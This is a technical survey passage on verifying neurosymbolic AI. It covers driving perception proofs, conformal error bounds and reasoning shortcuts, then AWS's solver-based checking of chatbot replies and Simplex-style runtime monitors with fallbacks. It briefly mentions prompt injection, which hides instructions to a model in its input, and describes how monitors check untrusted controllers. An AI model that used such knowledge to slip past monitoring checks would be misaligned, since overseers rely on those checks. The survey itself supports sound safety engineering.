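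Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a self-driving car as an example. A network receives a dashcam image and gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. The rule is that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may go otherwise. If the two are independent, the probability that the car must stop is

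1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.2) = 0.92.

DeepProbLog, a programming language for combining neural networks with logical rules, calculates the probability of a decision under any set of rules by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of symbols that lead to it. Some other designs use the rules only during training, when the network is penalized for breaking them. The finished network is simpler to run, but it can still break a rule on a new image.

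### The argument for verifiability

The case for these systems has three premises. People can read the rules and prove things about them. The network only has to recognise things, which is a smaller job than deciding what to do. And the symbols the network passes to the rules have meanings, so an engineer can state in ordinary words what the network must get right. If all three premises are true, engineers can check the network and the rules separately and combine the results.

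The premise about rules holds up well, at least in designs that keep using the rules after training. BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes, describes each scene with 21 yes-or-no symbols, so a computer can check a rule against all of the about 2.1 million possible combinations. The specification gap remains, since a car that stops only for red lights and pedestrians will not stop for a fallen tree.

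The network's job is smaller, but it still has no exact specification in terms of pixels, so engineers can prove local robustness or measure an error rate instead. Errors add up across symbols. If the network reads each handwritten digit correctly 98% of the time and the rules add five of them, only about 90% of the sums will use five correct readings.

The training determines whether the symbols mean what their names suggest. If people labelled every pedestrian and traffic light in the training images, the symbols probably do, at least roughly. But labels are expensive, so designers usually train the whole system on the final decisions alone, such as whether the driver stopped. The network can then use the symbols in any way that leads to the right decisions.

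### Verifying the network and the rules together

Engineers don't have to check the two parts separately. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, treat the network and the rules as one long calculation. In their driving example, two networks receive the same image. One gives the probability r of a red light and c of a car in front. The other chooses between braking, with probability b, and accelerating, with probability a = 1 − b. The rule is to brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The system complies if it brakes, or if it accelerates when there is neither, so the probability that it complies is

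b + a(1 − r)(1 − c).

With b = 0.7, a = 0.3, r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, this comes to 0.724.

A compiler can turn any set of such rules into an arithmetic circuit, which is a graph of additions, subtractions and multiplications. Compiling a large set can take very long, but engineers only have to do it once. A neural network also consists of arithmetic, so Manginas and colleagues attach the circuit to the networks' outputs and run an ordinary network verifier on the combined graph. Bound propagation then produces lower and upper limits on the final probability that hold for every image within a given distance of an example. If the lower limit is above 0.5, the system is robust for that example.

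Suppose the limits on the networks' outputs are 0.6 to 0.9 for b, 0.1 to 0.4 for a, 0.3 to 0.4 for r and 0.1 to 0.2 for c. Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of

0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.648.

The true minimum is 0.792, because a must be 0.4 when b is 0.6. Intervals give an upper limit of 1.152, which is impossible for a probability. As with the two ReLUs earlier, intervals don't account for how values depend on each other. Exact limits through the circuit take a lot of computation, because a solver may have to try every combination of lower and upper limits, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra symbol.

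Manginas and colleagues measured this trade-off on sums of handwritten digits. They compared a method that used intervals for both the network and the rules with a hybrid that used intervals for the network and the Gurobi optimiser to calculate exact limits through the rules. The table gives average limits on the probability of the correct sum when each pixel value can change by up to 0.001.

| Digits in the sum | Limits, intervals throughout | Limits, exact rules | Proved robust, intervals | Proved robust, exact rules |
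|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871–0.982 | 0.871–0.981 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 0.815–0.974 | 0.815–0.972 | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 0.763–0.965 | 0.764–0.962 | 81.2% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 0.716–0.958 | 0.731–0.928 | 76.7% | 78.3% |

The interval method was much faster than the hybrid method. When pixel values could change by up to 0.01, the hybrid method did not finish a single five-digit sum in 72 hours, although it could use up to 1,024 processor threads. The interval method finished every experiment using one thread. Marabou, a complete verifier, took an average of 314 seconds per image for the digit-reading network alone.

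The table shows that intervals lose little accuracy in the rules. It doesn't show how much accuracy they lose in the network, because both methods used intervals there. Marabou could have provided exact limits for comparison, but it doesn't support some of the operations in the full system.

The team also tried the driving example on real dashcam frames, using two six-layer networks with accuracies of 97.2% and 96.3%. Each check took about 0.09 seconds. For pixel changes of up to 0.00001, the verifier proved 97% of the test frames robust. The share fell to 83% at 0.0001, 6% at 0.0005 and zero at 0.001. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, the proofs therefore cover only changes smaller than one brightness step, which an ordinary image file can't record. Manginas and colleagues expect certified training to substantially increase the size of the changes that can be covered.

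The driving property is also weaker than it sounds, because the formula compares the two networks' outputs with each other and not with what is actually on the road. If a change to the image made one network miss a red light and the other accelerate, the system would still comply with the rule and count as robust.

### A statistical limit on perception errors

Engineers can measure how far the network's outputs are from the truth and design the rest of the system to tolerate errors of that size, without proving anything about the network itself. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit on the next one.

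Suppose an engineer has N past errors, sorted from smallest to largest, and accepts a probability α that the next error will exceed the limit. The limit is the error at position

(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 past errors and α = 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest of those errors. The new error is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places among the old ones, so it exceeds the limit at most 5% of the time. This works for any network and any distribution of errors.

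The 5% figure requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. Errors that arise independently under the same conditions are exchangeable. If an engineer collects errors in summer and the car then drives in snow, the new error will probably be among the largest, and the 5% figure no longer holds.

Symbolic reachability analysis uses a limit on perception error to check whether a vehicle is safe. It starts with the set of states the vehicle could be in, then uses the equations of motion, the controller and the error limit to compute a set that must contain the next state. It repeats this for every step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe as long as perception errors stay within the limit. The errors on one journey depend on each other, so Waite and colleagues set the limit using only the largest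 error from each journey. If the limit holds for 95% of whole journeys, so does the safety guarantee.

A single limit has to allow for the worst conditions everywhere, which makes the sets very large. But perception often fails mainly in certain states, such as at high speed, where images blur more. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into regions and calculate a separate limit for each. Since any of the limits could fail, they divide α among them. With seven regions and α = 5%, each limit has to hold with a probability of about 99.3%. They calculated the limits from 1,500 simulated journeys, so each limit was the tenth-largest error in its region.

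They tested this on the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car in a valley has to roll back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. A network estimated the car's position on the 1.8-unit track from an image, and the simulator supplied the exact speed. The images had a kind of blur that was not in the network's training data, which made the errors much larger in some places than in others.

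| Limits on the perception error | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One limit everywhere | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| One for each time step (earlier method) | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Three regions chosen by an optimiser | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven regions chosen by an optimiser | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With one limit everywhere, the car could be almost anywhere within half the track, so the result can't show that the car is safe. Using seven well-chosen regions halved the size of the largest set compared with the earlier method, but took five times as long. When a set overlaps two regions, the program has to follow each part separately.

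A 95% guarantee still allows one journey in 20 to leave the computed sets. As with the insurer's tests, stricter guarantees need more data. For a failure probability of one in a million with seven regions, conformal prediction needs about seven million journeys before it can give any limit. The guarantee also covers only journeys with the same controller and kinds of images. Waite and colleagues leave for future work both other controllers and the step from simulation to a real vehicle.

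Measuring these errors also requires knowing the true value of each symbol. The simulator supplied the car's true position, but a team that trains a system only on final decisions has no record of these values.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

A neural network can misread every symbol and the rules can still produce the right answer every time. Suppose a system receives two images, each of a handwritten 0 or 1, and applies exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The designers train it only on the answers, and the network learns to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The answers are still correct because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ.

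| True digits | Correct answer | Symbols from the network | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 doesn't change whether two digits differ, so more training examples of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. The system would also pass the checks described so far, because the rule is correct and the network's readings could be stable. The mistake would show up if someone reused the network with a different rule, such as one that gives 1 only when both digits are 1. The answers for 0, 0 and 1, 1 would then be wrong.

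Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a neurosymbolic system reaches a correct answer from the wrong symbols. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), this can happen whenever the rules allow it, and it affects many kinds of neurosymbolic system. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, the answers alone are not enough to identify the correct symbols.

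Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the shortcuts. They count the ways of mapping the true symbols to predicted ones that leave every training answer correct. In the XOR example, the network could map each of the four pairs of digits to either of the two pairs with the same XOR. That gives 2⁴ = 16 ways, and the 15 other than the correct reading are shortcuts. If the network has to read each image separately and in the same way, only the correct reading and the one that swaps 0 and 1 remain.

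*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, if two digits must add up to 3, replacing each digit d with 3 − d leaves the sum unchanged. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder kind, in which a network satisfies a rule trivially. For example, a network could satisfy the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" by never reporting a pedestrian.

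The driving rule has a symmetry too, since the car must stop for both red lights and pedestrians. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights will still stop the car correctly. But if engineers reuse it in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows the vehicle to pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians, the ambulance could drive into people. A proof that the vehicle always stops when the "pedestrian" symbol is on would not help, because the symbol would stay off.

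The insurer could have the same problem with photographs of damage. If it rejects claims for both river floods and rising groundwater, a network trained on its past decisions can reproduce them without telling the two apart. If the insurer later starts to cover groundwater, the system will pay the wrong claims.

### How common shortcuts are

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system on two tasks, XOR with three digits instead of two and adding two handwritten digits, using every possible combination of symbols. They kept only models that fitted the answers almost perfectly, 30 for each system and task. All the XOR models had learned a shortcut, as had 83% to 100% of the addition models, depending on the system.

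When the team made the models read each digit separately, all the shortcuts disappeared, but whether this remedy works depends on the rule. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout always changes the XOR of three digits, so training would correct the swap, but it never changes the XOR of two digits, so training would leave it in place.

Training data also matters. In another test, the models read each digit separately but were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each made up of two even or two odd digits. One system had an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. F1 falls when a system misses something or reports something that isn't there. Anyone who checked only the sums would have thought the system worked almost perfectly.

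On the real driving scenes of BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for the car's actions but only 39.4 for the 21 symbols behind them. Shortcuts explain only part of the low symbol score. Even a network trained directly on labelled symbols scored 60.3, partly because some labels were poor. The difference of about 21 points between the two symbol scores better indicates how much harm training on actions alone does.

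### What the remedies cost

The table lists the remedies that Marconato and colleagues tested in 2023.

| Remedy | Extra labels needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label the symbols | Symbols in training examples | Raised the symbol score on BDD-OIA from 39.4 to 60.5 |
| Train on a second task with the same symbols | Answers to the second task | Sums and products together raised the digit score from 0 to over 98 |
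| Read each input separately | None | Removed all shortcuts with complete data, but not with the even and odd pairs |
| Make the network able to rebuild the image from its symbols | None | No improvement in the digit score on the even and odd pairs |
| Push the network to use all symbols equally often | None | Raised the digit score on those pairs to 54 in one system, but not in the other two |

In principle, people can rule out every incorrect reading by labelling every symbol in every possible combination. But fully labelling 1,000 BDD-OIA scenes requires 21,000 yes-or-no judgements. On that dataset, adding symbol labels also reduced the action score from 71.4 to 68.2.

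A second task needs no symbol labels, but the designers have to find one whose answers change under the misreadings that the first task allows. Products work for digits because a misreading that preserves the sums usually changes the products. For the car, the second task would have to require different actions for pedestrians and red lights.

Later work tries to use very few labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image of each digit, and these ten labels are enough to choose between readings that give the same sums. In the XOR example, one labelled 0 would rule out the swap. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) also relies on prototypes, meaning typical examples of each symbol. Using prototypes is easier for digits than for traffic, because handwritten 7s look much more alike than pedestrians do. In the August 2026 version of their overview, Marconato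 and colleagues still regard finding effective remedies without high labelling costs as an open problem.

Testing a finished network for shortcuts may take less work than preventing them. A network that swaps 0 and 1 fails on the first labelled image. To catch one that reports pedestrians as red lights, testers need scenes with pedestrians and no red light. By the rule of three, 300 such scenes without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate in such scenes is below 1%. But every combination of symbols that matters needs its own test, and some are rare on real roads.

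### Are such systems verifiable by design?

Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), who favour neurosymbolic AI, argue in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that combining learning with formal reasoning can provide strong assurances by design. But they call the balance between these assurances and their limits, including the difficulty of scaling them up, "a core open challenge", especially in complex real-world use. One of their best examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs, which Lean then checks. AlphaProof works on formal statements from the start, so it avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is interpreting camera images.

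Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, go further and describe end-to-end verification of robots and vehicles as computationally intractable. The results of Manginas and colleagues don't really contradict this. Their method is fast because it is approximate, and for driving it proved robustness only to tiny changes in single images. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* proposes proving properties of each module under stated assumptions, then working out what follows for the whole system.

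That approach depends on someone writing the assumptions down. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend a contract for each connection between a network and the rules. For a pedestrian detector, the contract would set out the conditions in which the detector should work, such as sensor quality, and how uncertain its outputs are. Outside those conditions, the detector should report "unknown". Such a contract could include error limits like those of Waite and colleagues, whose study Ruchkin co-wrote.

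Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues want engineers to treat the symbols as "assurance boundaries rather than unquestionable ground truth". They also point out that a contract is not itself a guarantee. To check whether the detector meets it, engineers still need images in which someone has marked the pedestrians.

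## Language models checked by a logic solver

The insurer's chatbot works with text, so the symbols for its rules have to come from sentences instead of images. A language model can translate the policy document into logical rules once, then translate each reply into logical claims before the customer sees it. An SMT solver, a type of program that also helps verify networks and code, then checks whether the claims follow from the rules.

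### A policy with four rules

Suppose the policy document reads: "We cover burst pipes. We do not cover river floods unless you have bought the flood extension. You must report damage within 30 days." A model could translate this with four variables: the cause of the damage, whether the customer has the extension, the number of days before she reported the damage, and whether the policy covers it. The rules are:

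1. If cause = burst pipe and days ≤ 30, then covered.
2. If cause = river flood, extension = true and days ≤ 30, then covered.
3. If cause = river flood and extension = false, then not covered.
4. If days > 30, then not covered.

In a notation that many solvers read, rule 3 is

```
(=> (and (= cause RIVER_FLOOD) (not extension)) (not covered))
```

where `=>` means "if … then" and each operator comes before the things it joins.

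To check a reply, the model extracts the facts given in the conversation as premises and the claim to check as the conclusion. In the table, the chatbot tells every customer "Yes, you are covered", so the conclusion is always "covered".

| Customer's message | Premises after translation | Solver's verdict | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A pipe burst in my kitchen yesterday." | cause = burst pipe, days = 1 | Follows from rule 1 | Yes |
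| "The river flooded my cellar yesterday. I don't have the flood extension." | cause = river flood, extension = false, days = 1 | Contradicts rule 3 | No |
| "The river flooded my cellar yesterday." | cause = river flood, days = 1 | Undetermined | Depends on the extension |
| "The river rose yesterday and water burst in through a drain pipe. I don't have the flood extension." | cause = burst pipe, extension = false, days = 1 | Follows from rule 1 | No |

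For the burst pipe in the kitchen, the solver searches for a counterexample, as it would for a neural network, and finds none, because rule 1 excludes them all. For the flooded cellar without an extension, it finds no values that make the conclusion true. When the customer doesn't mention the extension, the conclusion could be true or false.

The drain-pipe reply passes the check although it is wrong, because the model recorded the cause as a burst pipe and the solver correctly proved that the policy covers burst pipes. An error in translating the policy document would do more damage. If the model overlooked the extension and wrote only "river floods are not covered", the checker would confirm a wrong "no" to every customer who had paid for flood cover.

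### Amazon's version

Researchers tried this division of labour before companies sold it. In 2023, Logic-LM used a language model to translate problems into a solver's language, and LINC used one to translate premises and conclusions for a theorem prover. LLM-Modulo, proposed in 2024, has models suggest plans and external checkers test them. Logic-LM and LINC retranslated the background rules for every question, so nobody could correct the translation in advance.

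Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, translates the policy once and reuses the translation. Its service, Automated Reasoning checks, became generally available in August 2025. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work for AWS, describe how the service works.

When a company uploads a document, the software splits it into passages. A language model translates each passage into variables and rules and fixes any that the solver's language doesn't allow. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines the rules. It checks for rules that contradict each other and variables that no rule uses. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a "fidelity report" that links every rule to sentences in the document and scores how much of the document the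 rules cover and how accurately.

People can read the rules in structured English, which the software produces from templates so that no model can misdescribe them. The solver can also generate scenarios, such as a customer with the extension reporting a river flood after ten days, and a person says whether the policy should cover them. This tests the rules without any translation from English. A test that pairs a customer's question with a sample answer checks the translation as well. AWS added automatic generation of these question-and-answer tests in November 2025 (*Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025).

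A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Checking every rule at two minutes each would take about 49 hours, and a reader could still miss how distant rules interact.

### Seven verdicts

During operation, several language models (three in the research paper) translate each reply separately, and the solver tests whether their translations mean the same thing. The confidence score is the share of translations that agree. By default, all three must agree, or the reply gets the verdict "translation ambiguous".

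Otherwise, a claim is "valid" if it follows from the rules and premises, "invalid" if it contradicts them, and "satisfiable" if it could be true or false. "No translations" means some text has no counterpart among the variables, and "too complex" means the input exceeded the service's limits. "Impossible" means the premises contradict the rules or each other. The service has to test for this before returning "valid", because every conclusion follows from a contradiction.

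An and colleagues met this problem with Ryanair's refund policy. An early sentence denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, while a later section makes exceptions, including for people denied boarding. The model had translated both as strict rules, so when someone tested the correct answer that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, the service returned "impossible" and listed the two conflicting rules. The policy also says that a passenger may be entitled to a refund after a five-hour delay, but doesn't make clear whether someone who still took the flight qualifies, and a solver can't settle what the company meant.

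The solver is most useful where several conditions interact. In one example from An and colleagues, a pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot tells her this isn't enough. The normal senior price is $35.75. If she buys $15 of park credit for $9, her discount shrinks, but the total still falls to $35.34. Two Claude models used as judges approved the chatbot's answer. The solver returned "satisfiable", with one example in which she gets in by using credit and another in which she doesn't get in.

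The service only reports its verdicts. The insurer's own software has to decide whether to send the reply, have the chatbot revise it or pass the question to a person.

### What "valid" does not cover

A "valid" verdict applies only to the parts of a reply that the service translated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The service may call this valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. If the chatbot says "You are covered, and a plumber will arrive within the hour", the insurer's four rules can confirm only that the customer is covered. The service lists the text it could not translate, so the insurer can hold back such replies.

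Translation also depends on how people describe the variables. AWS gives an example in *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks*. If a variable's description says only "works more than 20 hours per week", the service might not recognise "full-time". Someone has to anticipate the words customers will use, such as "the beck came over the wall" for a river flood.

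AWS also says that the service doesn't detect off-topic replies or protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the input. It supports only US English. The solver doesn't check whether its premises are true. If a customer wrongly says that she has the flood extension, a reply telling her she is covered will still count as valid. The insurer can avoid this error by taking that information from her record instead.

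### What the 99% measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" but doesn't name a data set or define accuracy. The closest published figure is An and colleagues' 99.4% "soundness". The two figures may measure the same thing, but this is an inference, since AWS published the announcement in August 2025 and Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) didn't post the first version of the paper until that November.

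An and colleagues define soundness as

1 − (wrong answers approved / all decisions).

A sound checker, in the usual sense, never approves a wrong answer. Soundness here is a rate, and it does not fall when the checker fails to approve correct answers. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge this and also report recall, the share of correct answers that the checker approves.

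The test used ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about 59 policy documents with answers written by people. The team kept 377 correct answers and produced most of the 186 others by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition or reversing a claim. They ran every example three times, which gave 1,689 decisions.

| | Approved as valid | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
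| Other answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |

The ten wrong approvals are 0.6% of all decisions, which gives the 99.4% figure, but they are 5.6% of the 179 approvals. The checker failed to confirm the answer in 962 of its 1,131 decisions on correct answers, so its recall was 14.9%, or about one in seven. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. A customer could easily read "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" as a claim that the checker recognises nearly all correct answers.

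The figures are also less precise than they would be with 1,689 independent decisions. Each example ran three times, so the ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four examples. An and colleagues note that mechanically altered answers may not resemble models' real errors.

Nobody had corrected the translated policies used in this test, so a company that checks its rules carefully might do better. On 62 test cases about Ryanair's policy, the checker approved 11 of the 44 correct answers and 2 of the 18 others when it used uncorrected rules. After people spent several hours correcting the rules, it approved 20 of the 44 and none of the 18. About a third of the cases were held out during the corrections. Zero wrong approvals in only 18 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%.

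### The cost of caution

Suppose 5% of the chatbot's replies are wrong, and a checker passes 1% of wrong replies and 60% of right ones. These numbers are invented to show the trade-off. Out of 2,000 daily replies, 100 are wrong and one of them passes. Of the 1,900 right replies, 1,140 pass. So one in 1,141 passed replies, or 0.09%, is wrong, compared with one in 20 before checking. But 859 replies, or 43%, go unconfirmed. Reading all of them at two minutes each would take nearly 29 hours of staff time a day.

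The next table repeats the calculation with rates that An and colleagues measured. This assumes the checkers would do as well on the insurer's questions, which may be too generous.

| Checker | Wrong answers passed | Right answers passed | Share of passed answers that are wrong | All answers unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1% | 60% | 0.09% | 43% |
| Amazon's, three translations must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% | 0.6% | 86% |
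| Amazon's, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% | 0.9% | 73% |
| LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking) | 8.8% | 55.0% | 0.8% | 47% |

Answers passed by Amazon's strictest setting are only slightly more likely to be right than those passed by the LLM judge, and the judge passes almost four times as many. But the solver would let through fewer wrong replies in total, about two a day compared with nine for the judge. If staff catch every error in the unconfirmed replies, using the solver instead of the judge would prevent seven wrong replies a day but require about 26 extra hours of reading. That may be worth it for decisions about large claims but probably not for questions about opening hours. The solver also identifies the rules behind each verdict, which matters to a company that has to justify its decisions to a regulator.

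The chatbot can revise unconfirmed answers instead of sending them all to staff. If a reply depends on the flood extension, it can add "if you have bought the flood extension" and try again. On policies from six businesses, corrected with human help, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. On the altered ConditionalQA set, the gain was smaller, from 10.5% to 19.2%. Both results count answers the checker approved, and no person confirmed that the revised answers were right.

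Repeated revision also gives a wrong answer more chances to pass. The ConditionalQA set includes 14 questions that the documents don't answer. After up to ten revisions, Amazon's checker approved answers to one of them. A panel of three LLM judges approved answers to nine, and three other methods approved answers to all 14.

### Testing translations with examples

In 2025, Raza and Milic-Frayling of the Qatar Computing Research Institute tested a different way to check translations. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, a model translates a logic puzzle and separately writes simple examples for each of the puzzle's conditions. The solver then tests whether the translation allows the examples it should allow and rules out the others.

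One puzzle says that Stacy repairs no type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A model might wrongly write that there is some type of machine they don't both repair. The faulty version allows a case where both repair televisions but only Yolanda repairs video recorders. The puzzle rules this out because both repair televisions, so the solver exposes the error.

With GPT-4, every answer that passed this test was correct on all five sets of puzzles, after the researchers corrected wrong answers in the data. On the hardest set, from American law school admission tests, only 21.7% of answers passed, or about 50. With no errors in so few answers, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%. On the other four sets, between 25.0% and 75.2% passed. In a sample of failures the researchers examined, about three-quarters had a wrong translation, so better translators should allow more answers to pass.

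The older GPT-3.5 produced five wrong answers that passed. In one, the model translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the puzzle and the example, so the two translations matched. In another, it merged "nice" and "kind" into one property, and no example had one property without the other. The insurer's checker could fail in the same way if every model treated the flooded drain as a burst pipe. These puzzles also state every relevant fact, which customers rarely do.

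### When translators agree

Agreement between translations is weaker evidence when they share a misunderstanding. Acar and Goldweber, who both work at AWS, measured this on AWS security rules in *Safe Autoformalization* (2026). Experts judged 20 cases in which a model had translated an English sentence several times. In five of them, choosing the most common meaning gave an unsafe rule, one that allowed something the English sentence forbade.

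For example, "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" could mean that every request needs some valid credential, or that it needs a stronger proof of identity plus a token that authorises payments. A service that enforces the stronger rule also meets the weaker one, but not the other way round. Acar and Goldweber use a solver to arrange the candidate rules from strongest to weakest. A language model starts with a strong rule and, at each step towards a weaker one, decides whether the extra cases that rule allows still satisfy the sentence. Wrongly rejecting those cases only makes the final rule stricter than necessary, but wrongly accepting them is dangerous because the rule then allows requests that the sentence forbids.

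The step-by-step method chose no unsafe rules in the 20 cases. When the same model judged each candidate separately, it chose an unsafe rule in five cases and rejected every candidate in another six. On 152 further sentences, the step-by-step method made at least three unsafe choices. The true number may be higher because the researchers inspected only the choices that an LLM judge had flagged. They proved in Lean that the method is safe if the model never wrongly answers yes, but whether the model meets that condition has to be tested.

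Even the reference answers for such tests can be unreliable. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which compares several models' translations into a logic for sequences of events, removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. The method then scored 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered sets. On driving law, the main obstacle was that the logic had no symbols for many things the law mentions. The insurer could have the same problem with a new policy document.

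People who check the translated rules also need help. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied policies that control who can use which computer resources. Language models explained these policies fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. When reviewers received readable summaries that software had checked against the formal policy, their accuracy on the hardest part of a review rose from 39% to 93%. A person's approval of a set of rules is therefore weak evidence unless someone has measured how well people understand them.

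### Proved inference, measured translation

*Position* (2026) argues that a system can use a language model as translator and still have a sound gatekeeper if a solver makes the final check, whereas a neural judge offers only probabilistic soundness. This is right about the inference, because if the rules, premises and conclusion are correct, a "valid" verdict is correct too, and another theorem prover can confirm it from the rules that the service lists. But the customer asked her question in English, and Amazon's checker, like a neural judge, has an error rate on the English reply. AWS's documentation says that the translation step "may contain errors".

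The insurer can measure both translations together by counting how many wrong replies the checker passes. By the rule of three, the insurer needs to test about 300 wrong replies, with none passing, to show that the checker passes fewer than 1%. If 5% of replies are wrong, staff have to grade about 6,000 replies to find 300 wrong ones, which takes 200 hours. Writing wrong replies on purpose is quicker, but they may not contain the mistakes the chatbot makes. The insurer also has to repeat the measurement when the policy or any of the translating models changes.

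AWS has since applied the approach to actions. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service, available in preview since December, that checks each request an AI agent makes to use a tool. A language model drafts the rules from company documents, and people approve them. A request to pay £350 to a particular account is already structured data, so the service has less English to translate than when it checks a chatbot's reply. But if the payment depends on whether a river or a burst pipe caused the damage, something still has to extract that fact from the customer's message.

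## Runtime checks, fallbacks and the combined reliability claim

The insurer needs a way to handle replies that fail a check. Control engineers handle the same problem with runtime assurance, which checks an untrusted component's output during operation and switches to a trusted fallback when the check fails.

The untrusted component in a system with runtime checks can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, added to these jets less than two years earlier, then levelled the wings and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's design doesn't depend on who or what is flying,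 so engineers can put the same kind of system around a neural network.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design, called Simplex, has an untrusted controller that does the normal work, a monitor, a simpler fallback controller, and a rule for switching between the controllers. Engineers verify everything except the untrusted controller.

The rule must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit now, and recoverable if the fallback can keep the system within those limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable because no brakes can stop the car in time.

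Suppose a car is heading for a wall at speed v, a distance d away. The fallback brakes at b = 8 m/s², the untrusted controller can accelerate at up to a = 4 m/s², and the monitor checks every t = 0.1 seconds. The untrusted controller could accelerate fully until the next check, so the rule lets it continue only if the car could still stop after that:

(v + at)²/(2b) ≤ d − vt − at²/2.

At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, the car could accelerate for one more interval and then need 26.0 metres to stop with 28.0 available, so the controller continues. If the car accelerates, then at the next check another interval of acceleration would leave it needing 27.0 metres with only 25.9 available. The fallback brakes at once, and the car stops 2 metres from the wall.

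For more complicated machines, nobody may be able to write such a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the current state and check that it leaves the machine in a condition it can safely maintain, such as a car being parked, an aircraft circling or a spacecraft staying in a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues note that these predictions can become less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

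The guarantee depends on the model of the machine. On a wet road where braking reaches only 5 m/s², the car in the example hits the wall at about 42 km/h, even though every component worked as verified. Engineers can assume the worst braking they expect, but the fallback will then intervene earlier on dry roads too.

The guarantee also requires the monitor and the fallback to run in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one can make the machine unsafe (*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, 2017). One remedy is to put them on a separate chip. *S3A* (2012) describes this variant and lists earlier uses of Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics.

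### Shields for controllers that learn

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, so it tries bad actions while it learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed a shield that blocks any action that could lead to a violation of the specification, during and after training. Unlike Simplex, which hands control to another controller, a shield restricts or replaces individual actions.

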